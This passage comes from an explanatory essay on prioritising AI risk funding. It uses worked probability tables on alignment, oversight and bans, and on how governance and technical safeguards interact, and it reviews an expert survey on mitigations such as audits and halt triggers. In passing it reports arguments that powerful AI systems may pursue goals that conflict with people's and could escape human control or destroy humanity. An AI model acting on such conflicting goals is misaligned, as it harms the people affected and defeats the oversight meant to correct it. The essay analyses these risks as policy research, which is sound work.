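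They estimate the risk of destruction by multiplying the chances that each of the four possibilities fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. The table uses their estimates for two imaginary people. The last row adds an invented accident-prevention programme that raises the chance of successful oversight by 10 percentage points but lowers the chance of a ban by 10.

| | Person who favours alignment | Person who favours a ban |
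|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 5% |
| Cultural plateau | 20% | 30% |
| Alignment | 50% | 20% |
| Oversight | 40% | 10% |
| Risk of destruction | 21.6% | 47.9% |
| Risk with accident prevention | 20.3% | 48.6% |

The same programme lowers the risk on one set of estimates and raises it on the other. A funder who thought the two sets equally likely to be right would expect the risk to fall by only 0.3 percentage points. They might do better to look for a programme that improves oversight without making a ban less likely. Such a programme could include publicising the accidents that safeguards prevent.

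In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc argues that Cappelen and his colleagues are too pessimistic about alignment. They argue that powerful AI systems will have goals that conflict with people's. Svarc replies that countries also have such goals, and that conflict alone doesn't show that AI systems will destroy humanity. He adds that power may be useful for almost any goal without being worth every sacrifice. He also finds their evidence against current alignment techniques weak. Many of the failures in one study they cite came from examples that researchers had designed to fail.

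Svarc's objections are good reasons to want a stronger argument, but he doesn't estimate how likely alignment is to succeed. Knowing that probability would change the estimated total risk a great deal, but it wouldn't settle whether the accident prevention programme is worthwhile. If the person who favours a ban raised their estimate for alignment from 20 to 70 per cent, the risk would fall from 47.9 to 18.0 per cent, but the programme would still raise it slightly, to 18.2. The chance that alignment fails multiplies the risk equally with and without the programme, so it can't change which risk is larger.

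### When governance and technical work need each other

A law that requires companies to pass a safety test does little good if nobody has a test that works, and it may do harm by giving dangerous systems a certificate. A reliable test also does little good if companies can skip it or ignore the result. Suppose that the total risk falls by half if a test works and companies have to act on it, and doesn't change otherwise. The expected reduction is then

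chance that the test works × chance that companies have to act on it × 50%.

| Chance that the test works | Chance that companies have to act on it | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 6% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 18% |

The technical project and the campaign for a law each add 4 percentage points alone, but together they add 16. If separate funders each judged one project on its own, they might reject both, even though the pair would have been a good investment.

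If one half is already in place, the money should go to the other. If the test has a 0.8 chance of working but only a 0.1 chance of being legally required, raising the chance of a requirement by 10 percentage points adds 4 percentage points to the expected reduction. Raising the test's chance of working by the same amount adds only half a point.

Governance can also make a technical project safer to fund. In the funder's example, the safeguard might raise the risk by encouraging wider use. Suppose the government has a 50 per cent chance of adopting a limit on deployment, and that with the limit the safeguard would cut the risk by 10 per cent even if the link was harmful. The safeguard's expected benefit would then rise from 6.6 to 8.1 per cent, even if the limit would achieve nothing without the safeguard.

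Technical work can help governance in the same way, reducing the risk without making any AI system safer. For example, if a better method of checking whether rivals comply with a joint limit raised the chance that upstream work succeeds from 0.2 to 0.3, the expected benefit of that work would rise from 6 to 9 per cent.

Governance and technical work can also replace each other. If every developer stopped building more powerful systems, a technique for making those systems safe would add no safety until development resumed. If the safest design were also the cheapest and most capable, companies would probably use it without a law requiring it. In these cases, funders should choose whichever is more likely to succeed per dollar.

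### What experts think would work

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to rate 27 measures that AI companies could take against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The table gives the lowest and highest agreement across these four risks for some of the most popular measures.

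| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before deployment | 70–86% |
| Independent audits before deployment | 62–87% |
| Risk committees, internal auditors and similar structures | 59–79% |
| Limits set by a third party that trigger a halt | 51–78% |

Uuk and colleagues report that experts considered measures run entirely by companies less effective unless they included independent oversight. In their comments, experts also favoured combining technical, organisational and regulatory measures. These opinions support the idea that governance and technical work depend on each other, but nobody has yet shown how much the measures reduce risk in practice.

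The ratings supply only part of what the decision rule needs. Uuk and his colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it, so the ratings don't include the chance of success. At least 91 per cent of experts considered each measure technically feasible, but that question was about scientific understanding, not whether a legislature would pass the law. The survey didn't measure costs either.

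The survey's ranking also reflects how many experts thought a measure would help, not how much they thought it would help. A measure that 90 per cent of experts expected to help slightly would score higher than one that half of them expected to remove most of the risk. The experts came mainly from universities and non-profit organisations, with only 8 per cent from industry, which would have to carry out the measures. The survey didn't ask about losing control of AI, so its ranking may not apply to the catastrophe that Carlsmith describes.

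The experts also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together. Almost two thirds of the experts included independent audits. A ban on high-stakes uses of AI ranked higher in these combinations than it did alone, which could mean that other measures make it more effective. However, Uuk and his colleagues warn that such differences may only reflect inconsistent answers to a long and complicated survey.

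The three measures with the most support (incident reports, risk assessments and independent audits) mainly produce information. As with the test that detects hard cases, their value depends on what people do with the results. Limits that trigger a halt would require action on some of those results, but they had less support. For at least one kind of risk, only about half of the experts agreed with them. A government that required audits but had no power to stop a release would have to trust companies to act on bad results, even when a rival was about to release a similar system.
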